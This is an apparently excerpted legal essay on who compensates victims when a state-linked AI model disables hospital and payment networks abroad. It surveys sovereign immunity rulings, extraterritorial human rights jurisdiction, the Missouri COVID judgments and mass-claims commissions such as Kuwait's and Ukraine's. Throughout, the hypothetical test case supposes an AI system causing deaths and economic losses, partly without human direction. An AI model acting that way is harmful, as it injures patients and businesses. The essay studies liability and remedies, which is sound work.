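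The British courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain said that Bahrain had infected their computers with FinSpy, and that discovering this had caused them psychiatric harm. British law removes immunity for death, injury or property damage "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that one act in the UK is enough, even if others took place abroad, and that hacking a computer in Britain from Bahrain is an act in Britain. The majority compared the hacking to a foreign state causing an explosion in Britain with a drone it controls from abroad.

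Lord Leggatt, dissenting, replied that people act where they are, so the hackers acted in Bahrain and only the effects were in Britain. He found no state that had denied immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory. This objection is serious, and the majority decided only that Britain had a reasonable basis for thinking its statute lawful, not what customary law requires.

| Rule | What must happen in the country of the lawsuit | Probable result for an attack run from abroad |
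|---|---|---|
| United States, FSIA | The whole wrong, including the act that leads to the injury | Immunity |
| United Kingdom, 1978 act | At least one act that causes the injury, even a remote one | No immunity for death, injury or damage to tangible property |
| European convention of 1972 and UN convention of 2004 (not in force) | The facts or act behind the injury, with the person responsible present | Immunity |
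| China, 2024 law | The state's conduct causing injury or property damage | Unclear |

The British majority's definition includes acts by "automated or remote means", which seems broad enough to cover an AI agent acting without human direction. A bereaved British family in the test case could therefore argue that State A has no immunity, though they would still have to establish legal attribution. An American family with the same evidence would probably lose at once.

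British payment companies would be no better off than American ones, because a claim for economic loss alone falls outside the exception (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). But money lost because of an injury can be recoverable. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to compensate Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident whose phones it had infected with spyware. LBC reported an award of £3,025,662.83, including £100,500 for pain and suffering and more than £2.5 million for lost future earnings. Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case, so the judgment is a poor guide to what happens when a state contests the evidence.

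A state at war has more protection. Italian courts had ordered Germany to compensate victims of Nazi crimes. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that this violated Germany's immunity. In its view, customary law still protects a state from civil lawsuits over what its armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict, even if they commit grave crimes. The Court did not decide whether the same is true in peacetime. Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling in 2014, more lawsuits followed, and Germany went back to the International Court in 2022. Italy then created a fund to compensate the victims with Italian taxpayers' money. If State A's armed forces had released the model during a war, the widow's claim against State A would fail in most countries.

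### State-owned developers and contractors

The widow might do better to sue the developer instead of the state. Under the FSIA, a company in which a foreign state directly owns a majority of the shares is immune unless an exception applies. British law protects a separate state-owned entity only when it exercises sovereign authority. Selling a model to a foreign customer is a commercial activity, so the developer probably wouldn't be immune under either system if the claim is about that sale. If the developer was running the model for State A's intelligence service, it might still be immune.

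If she wins against the company, she can normally collect only from the company. In *Bancec*, a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank, the US Supreme Court ruled that American courts should presume a state and its companies to be separate. Courts make exceptions when the state controls the company so extensively that the company is merely its agent, or when treating the two as separate would allow fraud or injustice. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court let a creditor of Venezuela pursue the national oil company's American assets because the government controlled the company so closely.

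Private contractors have a weaker claim to immunity. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, for hacking about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its customers, which were foreign governments. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because NSO was not a foreign state. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, which the judge later cut to a little over $4 million. In 2000, however, another appeals court had granted immunity to an American security firm that was following Saudi Arabia's direct orders. A private AI developer could try to rely on that precedent if a government had told it exactly what to do, but not if its model had done something the government never asked for.

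### Missouri v. China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven Chinese ministries, local governments and research bodies over Covid-19. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* lists Missouri's four original claims, which were that China had created a public nuisance, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, let the virus spread, and hoarded masks and other protective equipment. Judge Stephen Limbaugh dismissed all four because of immunity. In 2024 a divided appeals court revived only the hoarding claim, because private companies also hoard goods and Missouri alleged a direct effect in the United States.

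The same distinction would matter after an AI catastrophe. A claim that State A failed to regulate its developers, or hid what it knew, concerns how a state governs and would probably fail, as Missouri's claims about the virus did, but a claim that a state-owned developer sold a dangerous product would have a better chance.

Just before the trial, Missouri changed the legal basis of the hoarding claim from negligence to antitrust law, which avoided questions about whether China owed it a duty of care. None of the defendants appeared in court, and the judge entered a default judgment against them. In *Missouri v PRC* (2025), he accepted an expert's estimate that the hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. He added about $123 million for overpriced equipment and tripled the total, as antitrust law allows, to about $24.5 billion.

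The figure is hard to take seriously because, as the blog points out, the judgment doesn't discuss how to separate the effect of hoarding from everything else that spread the disease in Missouri, such as the state's late stay-at-home order. The FSIA also forbids punitive damages against foreign states, so tripling the damages may be unlawful against a foreign state itself.

Collecting a judgment is harder still, because a state's property has broader immunity than the state itself has from being sued. Missouri can seize property of the Chinese state in the United States only if China used that property for the commercial activity behind the claim, so it would have to find assets that China had used to hoard masks. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has said it will start with Chinese-owned assets, including farmland, but a Chinese company's land does not belong to the defendants.

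The rule is looser for separate state bodies that do business in the United States, since a winning claimant can seize any of their American property. Two of the defendants, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are such bodies. But Missouri had notified them of the lawsuit by email, which probably broke the rules. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) reports that Missouri left both of them out when it asked the State Department in November 2025 to deliver the judgment through diplomatic channels. The looser rule gives the widow another reason to sue a state-owned developer directly, since she may be able to seize an office or data centre it has in the United States.

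The same month, Mississippi won a default judgment of more than $25 billion against China. Most of it came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of about 20.8 million masks, gloves and similar items.

On 31 August 2026 the government of Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment, as The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) reported. They argue that the court had no jurisdiction over them and that Missouri never showed that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment. Missouri says the challenge comes too late.

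The city of Wuhan, the virology institute and the academy have sued Missouri in Wuhan for damaging their reputations. The court there formally accepted the case in November 2026, and the claimants want 356.44 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Experts quoted by the Salina Post (2025) thought the countersuit made Missouri even less likely to collect and might expose American assets abroad to retaliation. More than six years after suing, Missouri appears to have received no money.

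### An exception for cyberattacks or AI

Congress could change the American rule by passing the Homeland and Cyber Threat Act, a bill first introduced in the House of Representatives in 2019. The bill would let Americans sue a foreign state for injury, harm to reputation or loss of property from the hacking of a computer in the United States, wherever the hackers were. The Supreme Court could achieve part of the same result by rejecting the "entire tort" rule.

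US terrorism law offers a precedent. A 2016 law lets victims of a terrorist attack in the United States sue a foreign state even if the state's own wrongful act took place abroad. President Obama vetoed it because he feared other countries would respond by allowing lawsuits against the United States, but Congress overrode the veto. In August 2025 a judge in New York refused to dismiss a case that families of the September 11 victims brought against Saudi Arabia.

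Obama's objection applies at least as strongly to hacking. When the Democratic Party sued, Russia turned the accusation back on the United States, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Ted Folkman, a lawyer quoted by the Transnational Litigation Blog, responded to Missouri's lawsuit by asking whether, by the same logic, foreign courts should have heard claims that the United States hoarded vaccines in 2021. China's 2024 law lets Chinese courts respond in kind if another country gives China less immunity than Chinese law gives foreign states.

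The objection is strongest against an exception that covers spying, which the United States does on a large scale. It is weaker against an exception limited to deaths, injuries and physical damage caused by AI systems. Governments rarely want the freedom to disable foreign hospitals, and Britain already accepts the risk of retaliation for a rule of roughly this scope. Such an exception could apply wherever the servers were and could treat a state-owned developer like a private one.

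It would also need its own rule on collection. If claimants could seize only the property that State A had used in the attack, they would mostly find servers in State B, beyond the reach of the court that gave the judgment. Congress has made it easier for some victims of terrorism to collect from companies that the responsible state owns. A similar rule for AI would give the widow a real chance of payment, but would also give foreign investors a reason to keep their assets out of any country that adopted it.

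## Human rights duties towards people abroad

A human rights complaint avoids two of the obstacles that block other claims. A state cannot plead sovereign immunity before an international body whose authority it has accepted, and victims can file the complaint themselves instead of waiting for their government to act. The widow in State D could therefore accuse State A of failing to protect her husband's life because it left the developer unsupervised. But human rights treaties generally oblige a state to protect only people within its "jurisdiction", and her husband may never have been in State A.

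Jurisdiction in this sense is a relationship between a state and a person, not a court's power to hear a case. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the Latin American and Caribbean states that have accepted its authority, treats this relationship as a precondition for responsibility. Without it, a state cannot have violated the victim's treaty rights, even if the harmful conduct was the state's own. One reason for the limit is that a government cannot secure everyone's rights everywhere without interfering in territory that other governments control.

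### Control over territory and over people

A state normally has jurisdiction over everyone in its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights summarised the main situations in which jurisdiction extends abroad. A state has jurisdiction over an area that it effectively controls, usually after military action. It also has jurisdiction over people whom its agents control, such as prisoners. The Court has extended this to specific acts of violence with "an element of proximity", such as the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, for which it held Russia responsible in 2021.

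Jurisdiction is harder to establish for attacks from a distance. In 2001 the Court rejected a complaint from relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television building in Belgrade, because the bombing did not bring the victims within the jurisdiction of the states that carried it out. In July 2025, however, it held that Russia had jurisdiction over people its forces attacked in Ukraine, even outside the areas they occupied, and relied partly on how extensive and carefully planned the attacks were. The Court might apply the same reasoning to a government that deliberately used AI to disable foreign hospitals. In the test case State A planned nothing, so neither exception helps the widow.

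### Control over the source of the harm

A third test would help her. It places people abroad under a state's jurisdiction if a harmful activity in that state causes a violation of their rights, because the state controls the activity and can stop it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted this test in a 2017 opinion. Colombia had requested the opinion in 2016, amid concern about how a planned canal across Nicaragua might affect people on the Colombian island of San Andrés, according to ESCR-Net's *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*. The court rejected Colombia's narrower suggestion that a treaty protecting the Caribbean Sea might give its members jurisdiction throughout the area it covers.

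Dipublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* describes this as the first such ruling by a human rights court and criticises the judges for leaving its limits unclear. The judges also wrote that states must give victims "prompt, adequate and effective redress" even if the activity was lawful. Taken literally, this makes states liable even when they have breached no obligation. But the authority for it is thin. The Court cited the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, which do not settle who pays, and elsewhere in the opinion it tied responsibility to a failure to prevent the harm.

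In 2019 sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were violating their rights by doing too little about climate change. *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2021), the ruling in *Sacchi v. Argentina*, adopted the Inter-American test and added that the state must have been able to foresee the harm. The committee found that Argentina could regulate its emissions and had known about their effects for decades, and that the children had shown significant harm, such as worsening asthma and repeated malaria. Argentina could not avoid responsibility on the ground that other countries had also contributed.

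The children lost anyway, because they had not gone to Argentina's courts first. They argued that people harmed by pollution from a country they have no link with should not have to use its courts first, and that a procedural rule might bar claimants living abroad. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child replied that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse claimants from trying it.

In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that states have jurisdiction over people abroad who are harmed by their emissions. Six Portuguese claimants, aged between 11 and 24, had accused Portugal and 32 other states of endangering them through climate change, and the judges unanimously dismissed the case, the Law Gazette reported. They found that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the claimants, who had not used the Portuguese courts first, according to the Climate Litigation Database's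 *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States*. The judges accepted that states control emissions from their territory and that those emissions harm people abroad, but held that jurisdiction requires control over the victim, not just over the victim's interests. Otherwise, they reasoned, almost anyone in the world could claim against almost any European state, and governments could not tell to whom they owed duties.

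Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* agrees that the ruling fits earlier cases and that a different ruling might have flooded the Court with claims. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) points out that the ruling leaves a gap in protection and departs from the approach of the other two bodies.

The European Court of Human Rights limited its ruling to climate change and expressly left aside "more localised transboundary environmental harm". An AI catastrophe with one known developer looks more like a chemical spill than global warming, so the worry about unlimited claims is weaker. But a chemical company's home state does not control the people downstream either. To help the widow, the judges would have to give up that part of their reasoning, and I doubt they would do so in a first case about software.

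Two rulings from July 2025 point towards wider duties. The Inter-American Court's opinion on the climate emergency calls for enhanced due diligence by states. Germany's Constitutional Court decided a case brought by Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. They objected that the United States relayed drone signals through its base at Ramstein, in Germany. The court said that Germany's constitution can oblige the state to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found no such danger, and the Yemenis lost. State B, whose servers ran the model, is in a similar position to Germany, although a single catastrophe is unlikely to count as a systematic violation.

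### Whether the right to life requires states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They point out that experts disagree about how large this risk is, but few can rule it out, and nobody could repair the damage. The precautionary principle was written for such situations. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

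The Rio Declaration is about the environment, so the argument needs the precautionary principle to apply more widely. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a world trade agreement on food safety, and the courts of the European Union. But their footnotes also show that the principle's legal status is unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general rule of international law, and in 2011 the judges of the law of the sea tribunal saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law.

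The principle must also require governments to act, not merely permit them to. The best support for this is again the 2011 opinion, in which the judges held that due diligence includes responding to "plausible indications of potential risks". James Crawford, a leading international lawyer, read the principle more modestly, as a justification for regulating early. A stronger version would make developers prove a model is safe before releasing it, but Druzin and colleagues concede that this does not have enough international support.

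Human rights law has courts and committees that could enforce the duty. States must protect life against private companies and even natural disasters, so it should not matter if no human directed the AI. Foreseeability is a harder question. When someone says the police should have protected them, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person. The test is less strict for dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip near houses, which a state must regulate before anyone in particular is in danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats AI as one of these dangerous activities.

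That is reasonable, but the precedents involve much better-understood dangers. In the rubbish tip case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, experts had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 decision in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Australian islanders in 10 to 15 years. The committee found no violation of the right to life, but upheld the islanders' complaint on other grounds.

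Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis object that regulation would give up sure benefits to avoid speculative harm. In reply, the article cites Cass Sunstein, a prominent opponent of broad precaution who still accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply works better for extinction than for the test case, which is terrible but not irreversible for humanity.

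Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American opinion for jurisdiction over harm to people abroad, and think it clearly extends to AI. The European Court had refused to extend jurisdiction in this way a year earlier, when it dismissed the Portuguese case. The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because State A's own residents would die too and could complain about their own government beforehand. On the day it dismissed the Portuguese case, the European Court held that Switzerland had violated its residents' rights through inadequate climate regulation. The extinction argument is therefore more useful for demanding regulation before a catastrophe than for compensating foreigners afterwards. A state could still choose how to regulate, so a licensing law with modest requirements might be enough.

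### What human rights bodies can order

The right to a remedy obliges the state to investigate a suspicious death and give the family a way to obtain redress. Druzin and colleagues argue that after an AI attack, this would include prosecuting the people responsible for the system. If the state fails to meet these duties, an international body can intervene, but its powers depend on the treaty.

The European Court can order a state to pay compensation. In *Öneryıldız* it awarded €33,750 each to a father who had lost nine close relatives and to his three surviving sons for their suffering. It awarded Litvinenko's widow €100,000. Companies can also claim, and in 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The Inter-American Court also regularly orders states to provide medical care, reopen investigations, apologise or change their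 laws. The UN committees can only state their findings and recommend a remedy.

Governments are better at paying modest sums than at changing their behavior. Russia never paid the Yukos shareholders. The European Implementation Network, which monitors compliance, has found that states have yet to fully implement more than 40% of the European Court's leading judgments from the previous decade. In the Inter-American system, Basch and colleagues found in 2010 that states had fully carried out 36% of the remedies they studied and ignored half. The Open Society Justice Initiative, also in 2010, estimated that states complied satisfactorily with around 12% of the UN Human Rights Committee's decisions. These last two figures are old, but I know of no reason to expect much better when the sums are larger and the victims are foreign.

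### What companies must do

Human rights treaties bind states, so the widow cannot use them to bring a complaint against the developer. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, check for them in advance, and help remedy any harm they have caused. For an AI developer, that would presumably mean assessing, before selling a model, how it could endanger people, and setting up a way for victims to complain. But as Druzin and colleagues note, the principles create no legal obligation for companies.

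Under the principles, governments should also remove barriers that keep victims out of court. But the official commentary says that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. State A could cite this, since the developer ran the model in State B.

A treaty might turn some of these expectations into law. The Human Rights Council started negotiations in 2014, over the opposition of the United States and the council's EU members. The 2023 draft would require states to make companies liable for human rights abuses and to open their courts to foreign victims, which could reduce disputes over where those victims can sue. Governments had still not agreed on a text after their eleventh round of talks in October 2025.

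### What the widow could obtain

Her prospects depend on which complaints procedure State A has accepted.

| Body that can hear complaints against State A | Would she fall within State A's jurisdiction? | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|
| European Court | Probably not | Order compensation |
| Inter-American Court | Probably, if she proves causation | Order compensation and other measures |
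| UN Human Rights Committee | Perhaps, if the effect on life was direct and foreseeable | Recommend a remedy |
| None | The question would not arise | Nothing |

Neither China nor the United States accepts individual complaints to any UN human rights committee. The United States has also never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can examine complaints against the United States under the older American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, but it can only make recommendations.

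Suppose State A is a Latin American country that has accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. The widow would first have to try State A's courts, unless she could show that they offered no realistic remedy, and then go through the Commission, so a judgment could easily take a decade. She would still face the same problems of foreseeability and causation as a government bringing a due diligence claim. Proving that State A controlled the activity could be easier if it owned the developer. At €100,000 for each death, the 2,000 families would receive €200 million, less than 0.1% of the total losses. Shops and banks would probably recover nothing through the Court, because the Inter-American convention does not protect companies.

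Her position is stronger if State A is European and she sues there. The European Court of Human Rights has held that foreign relatives who bring a civil claim in a state's courts come within its jurisdiction for that purpose, so the state must give them a fair hearing. The relatives in that case had sued Italy over the same Belgrade bombing. A state that opens a criminal investigation into deaths abroad may similarly owe the families a proper investigation. Neither duty guarantees compensation, but an investigation could produce the test results and internal warnings she needs for her claim against the developer.

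She may find jurisdiction easiest to establish against State D, where her husband lived. If its government had ignored warnings about hospital networks for years, she could argue that it failed to protect his life. If she won, State D's taxpayers would pay for harm that began in State A.

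## Claims commissions for very many victims

Courts and human rights bodies decide cases one at a time. At one working day per case, a court would need about eight years for the 2,000 bereaved families in the test case, before hearing any claims from shops or banks. After some wars and revolutions, governments have instead set up mass-claims commissions, which use simplified methods to decide very many claims from one event. The largest paid more than $52 billion for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Another awarded more than $300 million, but nobody seems to have paid it.

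### How a commission decides so many claims

A mass-claims commission is usually created by a peace agreement, a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution. The founding text specifies the event, dates and kinds of loss covered, who may file claims, and where the money comes from. The commission may need hundreds of staff, unlike the three-member commission under the space treaty, which would settle a dispute between governments.

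The staff first sort claims into categories so that they can decide each legal question once for everyone it affects. For common and fairly similar losses, the commission can pay a fixed sum, and claimants only have to prove that the event happened to them, not how much they lost. Small claims also need less evidence than large ones, since a refugee is less likely than an oil company to have receipts.

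A computer can do most of the checking for some claims. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled the Kuwait claims, compared the names of people who said they had fled with departure records from governments and other organisations. It then examined a sample of the unmatched claims and applied the results to the rest of them.

Suppose 200,000 shops file similar claims and the staff check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 700 are valid, the share of valid claims among all 200,000 is probably between 67% and 73%. The commission could pay every shop 70% of the standard amount, which would give shops with valid claims 30% too little and compensate shops with invalid ones, or it could examine the group's claims more closely. The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size, so checking 1,000 files would give nearly the same accuracy for two million shops. Halving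 the margin of error would require checking four times as many files.

### Iraq and Kuwait

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss from the invasion and occupation, and Iraq accepted this. The UN Compensation Commission could therefore work more like an administrative office than a court, according to its final report, contained in the *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022).

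Governments filed nearly all of the roughly 2.7 million claims, on behalf of their citizens and companies as well as themselves. UN agencies filed for people who had no government to file for them, including many Palestinians.

| Category | Losses covered | Successful claims | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait: $2,500 a person or $5,000 a family | 852,499 | $3.1 billion |
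| B | Serious injury, or the death of a close relative: $2,500 each, up to $10,000 a family | 3,935 | $13 million |
| C | Individuals' losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.2 billion |
| D | Individuals' losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | $3.5 billion |
| E | Companies' losses | 3,703 | $26.4 billion |
| F | Losses of governments and international organisations, including environmental damage | 290 | $14.1 billion |

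The $2,500 for a death was a minimum, and families with larger losses could claim more under other categories. Companies, governments and international organisations still received 78% of the money. The largest award, $14.7 billion to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, exceeded the total awarded to all individuals (The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*).

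Claimants could show that a loss was direct by linking it to one of a list of accepted causes, such as military operations, the breakdown of civil order, or having to leave Iraq or Kuwait during the seven months of occupation and war. The commission did not pay for losses that resulted only from the trade embargo against Iraq. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the $352 billion claimed.

The money came from Iraqi oil exports. The Security Council set Iraq's contribution at 30% of the revenue, but Iraq sold very little oil legally until the end of 1996, so early payments depended partly on Iraqi assets frozen abroad. The rate fell to 25% in 2000, to leave more for the needs of ordinary Iraqis, and to 5% in 2003. Iraq stopped contributing in late 2014 while it fought Islamic State. It resumed in 2018 at 0.5% and was paying 3% by 2020.

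Injured and bereaved people received the first payments in June 1994. The last payment, $629 million, came in January 2022, more than 27 years later. Most individuals were paid sooner, because everyone in categories A to C received up to $2,500 before anyone in the other categories received anything. The commission had paid category B in full by the end of 1996, and nearly all of categories A and C by September 2000. It never paid interest, so inflation reduced the real value of the awards to those who waited longest.

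Running the commission cost $426 million, or about $158 per claim. Its speed led to some mistakes. An investigation found about $83 million in duplicate and excessive awards, affecting 30,000 claims. The commission wrote off $30 million that it could not recover, a small share of the $52.4 billion it awarded.

A more serious objection is that roughly two-thirds of the money came from Iraqi governments that had not attacked anyone, because it was paid after the 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Iraq also could not appeal, though it could comment on claims and take part in some hearings.

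### Payment for environmental damage

Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to about 700 oil wells, which burned for up to ten months. Twelve governments claimed about $85 billion for environmental damage and the costs of responding to it. The UN Compensation Commission left these claims until last and finished them in 2005, awarding $5.3 billion. In many places nobody had measured the state of the environment before the war, so it was difficult to separate the damage from older pollution. The commission notes that it gave Iraq $14 million from the fund for technical help in contesting the claims. This was more than all the category B claimants together received.

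Of the $5.3 billion, $4.3 billion was for restoration work that Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not yet done. The panels specified which places to restore and how, and independent reviewers checked how the governments spent the money. Some of the projects were still unfinished in 2022. An AI commission could likewise pay hospitals to rebuild their networks, then check that they had done so.

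### Frozen assets and unpaid awards

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal shows that a commission can pay claimants even if the defendant admits nothing. In November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran released the hostages and the United States released most of the assets. An account for paying successful American claimants received $1 billion of the money, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

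Americans filed most of the nearly 4,000 claims, largely over broken contracts and seized property. Nine arbitrators, three from each country and three from elsewhere, heard the larger cases individually. Hearing the small claims this way would have taken far too long, and in 1990 Iran settled them for a lump sum of $105 million, which an American commission divided. American claimants have received more than $2 billion in total. Iran stopped topping up the account in the 1990s, but by then most of the American claimants had been paid. The accords barred the hostages themselves from filing claims, which was one of the conditions of their release.

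Eritrea and Ethiopia created a commission in the agreement that ended their 1998–2000 war. They promised to treat its decisions as binding, but set aside no money. In August 2009 it awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $164 million to Eritrea. If they had offset the two sums, Eritrea would have owed about $10 million. Neither is known to have paid anything, and their relations remained hostile until 2018.

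### Ukraine: claims but no fund

Ukraine is trying to set up a claims commission, but Russia, the state it wants to hold liable, refuses to take part. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, set up a Register of Damage in 2023, which began taking claims in April 2024. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that people, businesses and public bodies had filed 210,000 claims by 21 November 2026. All 43 categories of claim, from torture to environmental damage, have been open since 30 September.

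The Register of Damage for Ukraine checks whether claims are eligible but does not value them. It had accepted about 58,000 of the first 190,000 or so claims and was still reviewing the rest, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine opens new categories of claims for compensation*. People who lost their homes can estimate the loss themselves. These estimates average €60,000 to €62,000, according to the register's director in Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 27,000 applications have been submitted to register of losses* (2025).

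A separate commission is to decide what each claim is worth. Its founding convention opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. By 6 October 2026 it had 41 signatories, but only ten states and the European Union had ratified it (Council of Europe's *International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026)). The convention needs 25 ratifications, from members that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. Ukraine's envoy to the Council of Europe blamed domestic procedures for the slow pace and said about ten more countries planned to ratify soon (ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026)).

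The convention does not guarantee that victims will be paid. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026), the commission must treat Russia as responsible, and Russia is expected to pay. Other members do not have to fund awards, and claimants cannot enforce awards in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. A compensation fund "still needs to be put in place", according to the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026).

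Teraz.sk's *Ukrajinci podali skoro 200.000 žiadostí o odškodnenie za ruskú inváziu* (2026) reports that Russia has rejected the scheme. To join, Russia would have to accept responsibility and pay either the awards or "some other amount agreed to by Ukraine". The second option would allow a peace deal in which victims receive much less than the commission has awarded.

Ukraine wants frozen Russian state assets to be the main source of payment, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Council of Europe launches International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. At the end of 2025 the European Union held about €210 billion (roughly $245 billion) of these assets. This was about a quarter more than the direct damage to Ukraine by then, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression* puts at $195 billion. But the money still belongs to Russia. In December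 2025 EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of lending against the assets, partly because Belgium, where most of them are held, feared having to repay Russia.

### What a commission needs

| Commission | Responsibility | Source of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Iraq accepted it | Iraqi oil exports | Paid almost in full |
| Iran–United States | Arbitrators decided it claim by claim | Frozen Iranian assets | Paid more than $2 billion to Americans |
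| Eritrea–Ethiopia | Arbitrators decided it | None set aside | No known payment |
| Ukraine | The convention assumes it; Russia has not accepted it | None yet | No payment |

Available funds seem to matter most in determining whether claimants are paid. Eritrea and Ethiopia had a peace agreement and binding awards, but no fund. Iran had not accepted the American claims when it signed the accords, yet claimants collected because the money was already in an account.

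Settling who is responsible before processing claims matters more as the number of claims grows. Arbitrators could consider liability in each large Iranian case, but not in each of the 2.7 million claims against Iraq. A political settlement can provide both the money and the acceptance of responsibility, although governments may bargain away some victims' claims to get it, as the United States did with the hostages' claims against Iran. Iraq's settlement followed a military defeat and sanctions on its oil, and injured states could hardly put that kind of pressure on a major AI power.

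### A commission for the test case

If State A agreed to a commission with the 40 injured states, it could promise to pay without admitting a breach of international law, as the Soviet Union did over its satellite. The agreement would name the model, the dates and the losses covered, and require the developer and the server company to hand over their logs.

The commission should decide causation once, at the start. A technical panel would compare those logs with records from hospitals and payment companies, then publish a list of every system the model disabled and for how long. Claimants would only need to link their loss to one of these outages. They would not have to explain how the model worked or show that anyone was careless.

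| Loss | How to pay it | Evidence of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A fixed first payment, then individual review | Patient's records from a listed hospital, and a medical opinion |
| Injury or delayed treatment | Fixed sums by severity | Admission or cancellation records |
| Small firms' lost sales | A formula, checked by sampling | Sales data from before, during and after the outage |
| Losses of hospitals, banks, large firms and governments | Individual review | System logs, invoices and audited accounts |

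Claims for deaths are harder to assess than they look, because people die in hospitals every week. If a hospital normally has 10 deaths a week and had 25 during the outage, the model probably caused about 15, but the records may not show which 15. The commission could make a first payment of $50,000 to all 25 families and have doctors review the cases afterwards. If every affected hospital had the same pattern, about 3,300 families would receive the first payment, at a cost of $167 million. That is less than 0.06% of the $300 billion in losses, which is too little to justify making families wait while experts argue.

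For a small firm, the commission could calculate:

**lost profit = (usual sales − actual sales − sales made up later) × share of each sale left after costs saved**

A café that usually takes $10,000 a week took $3,000 in cash during the outage and made up $1,000 in sales afterwards, so it lost $6,000 in sales. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar after ingredients and other costs it avoided during the outage, its loss was $2,400. Payment companies have most of these figures, so a computer could calculate the loss before the owner filled in a form. Staff would check random samples by country and type of business, because cash sales are easy to understate. They would also have to check claims against insurance payouts to avoid paying for the same loss twice.

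The agreement would need a cut-off for claims from suppliers further down the chain, as the oil funds have. Otherwise the number of claims could grow almost without limit. A commission cannot use sampling to decide whether a wholesaler's loss is too remote.

The Kuwait claimants received 15% of what they had claimed. If the commission awarded the same share of the $300 billion in losses, State A would owe $45 billion, or $2.25 billion a year over 20 years without interest. The share should probably be higher, because the $300 billion is the actual loss rather than the amount claimed, which can be inflated. State A could raise the money from its AI companies, much as Iraq paid from its oil revenue. The commission should pay the families and the injured first, and small firms before banks.

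### If no state accepts responsibility

The Security Council could impose a commission on State A, as it did on Iraq, unless State A or a close ally had a veto. The 40 injured states could still create one by themselves, as Ukraine's supporters are doing. Their commission could collect claims, match records and work out what everyone had lost.

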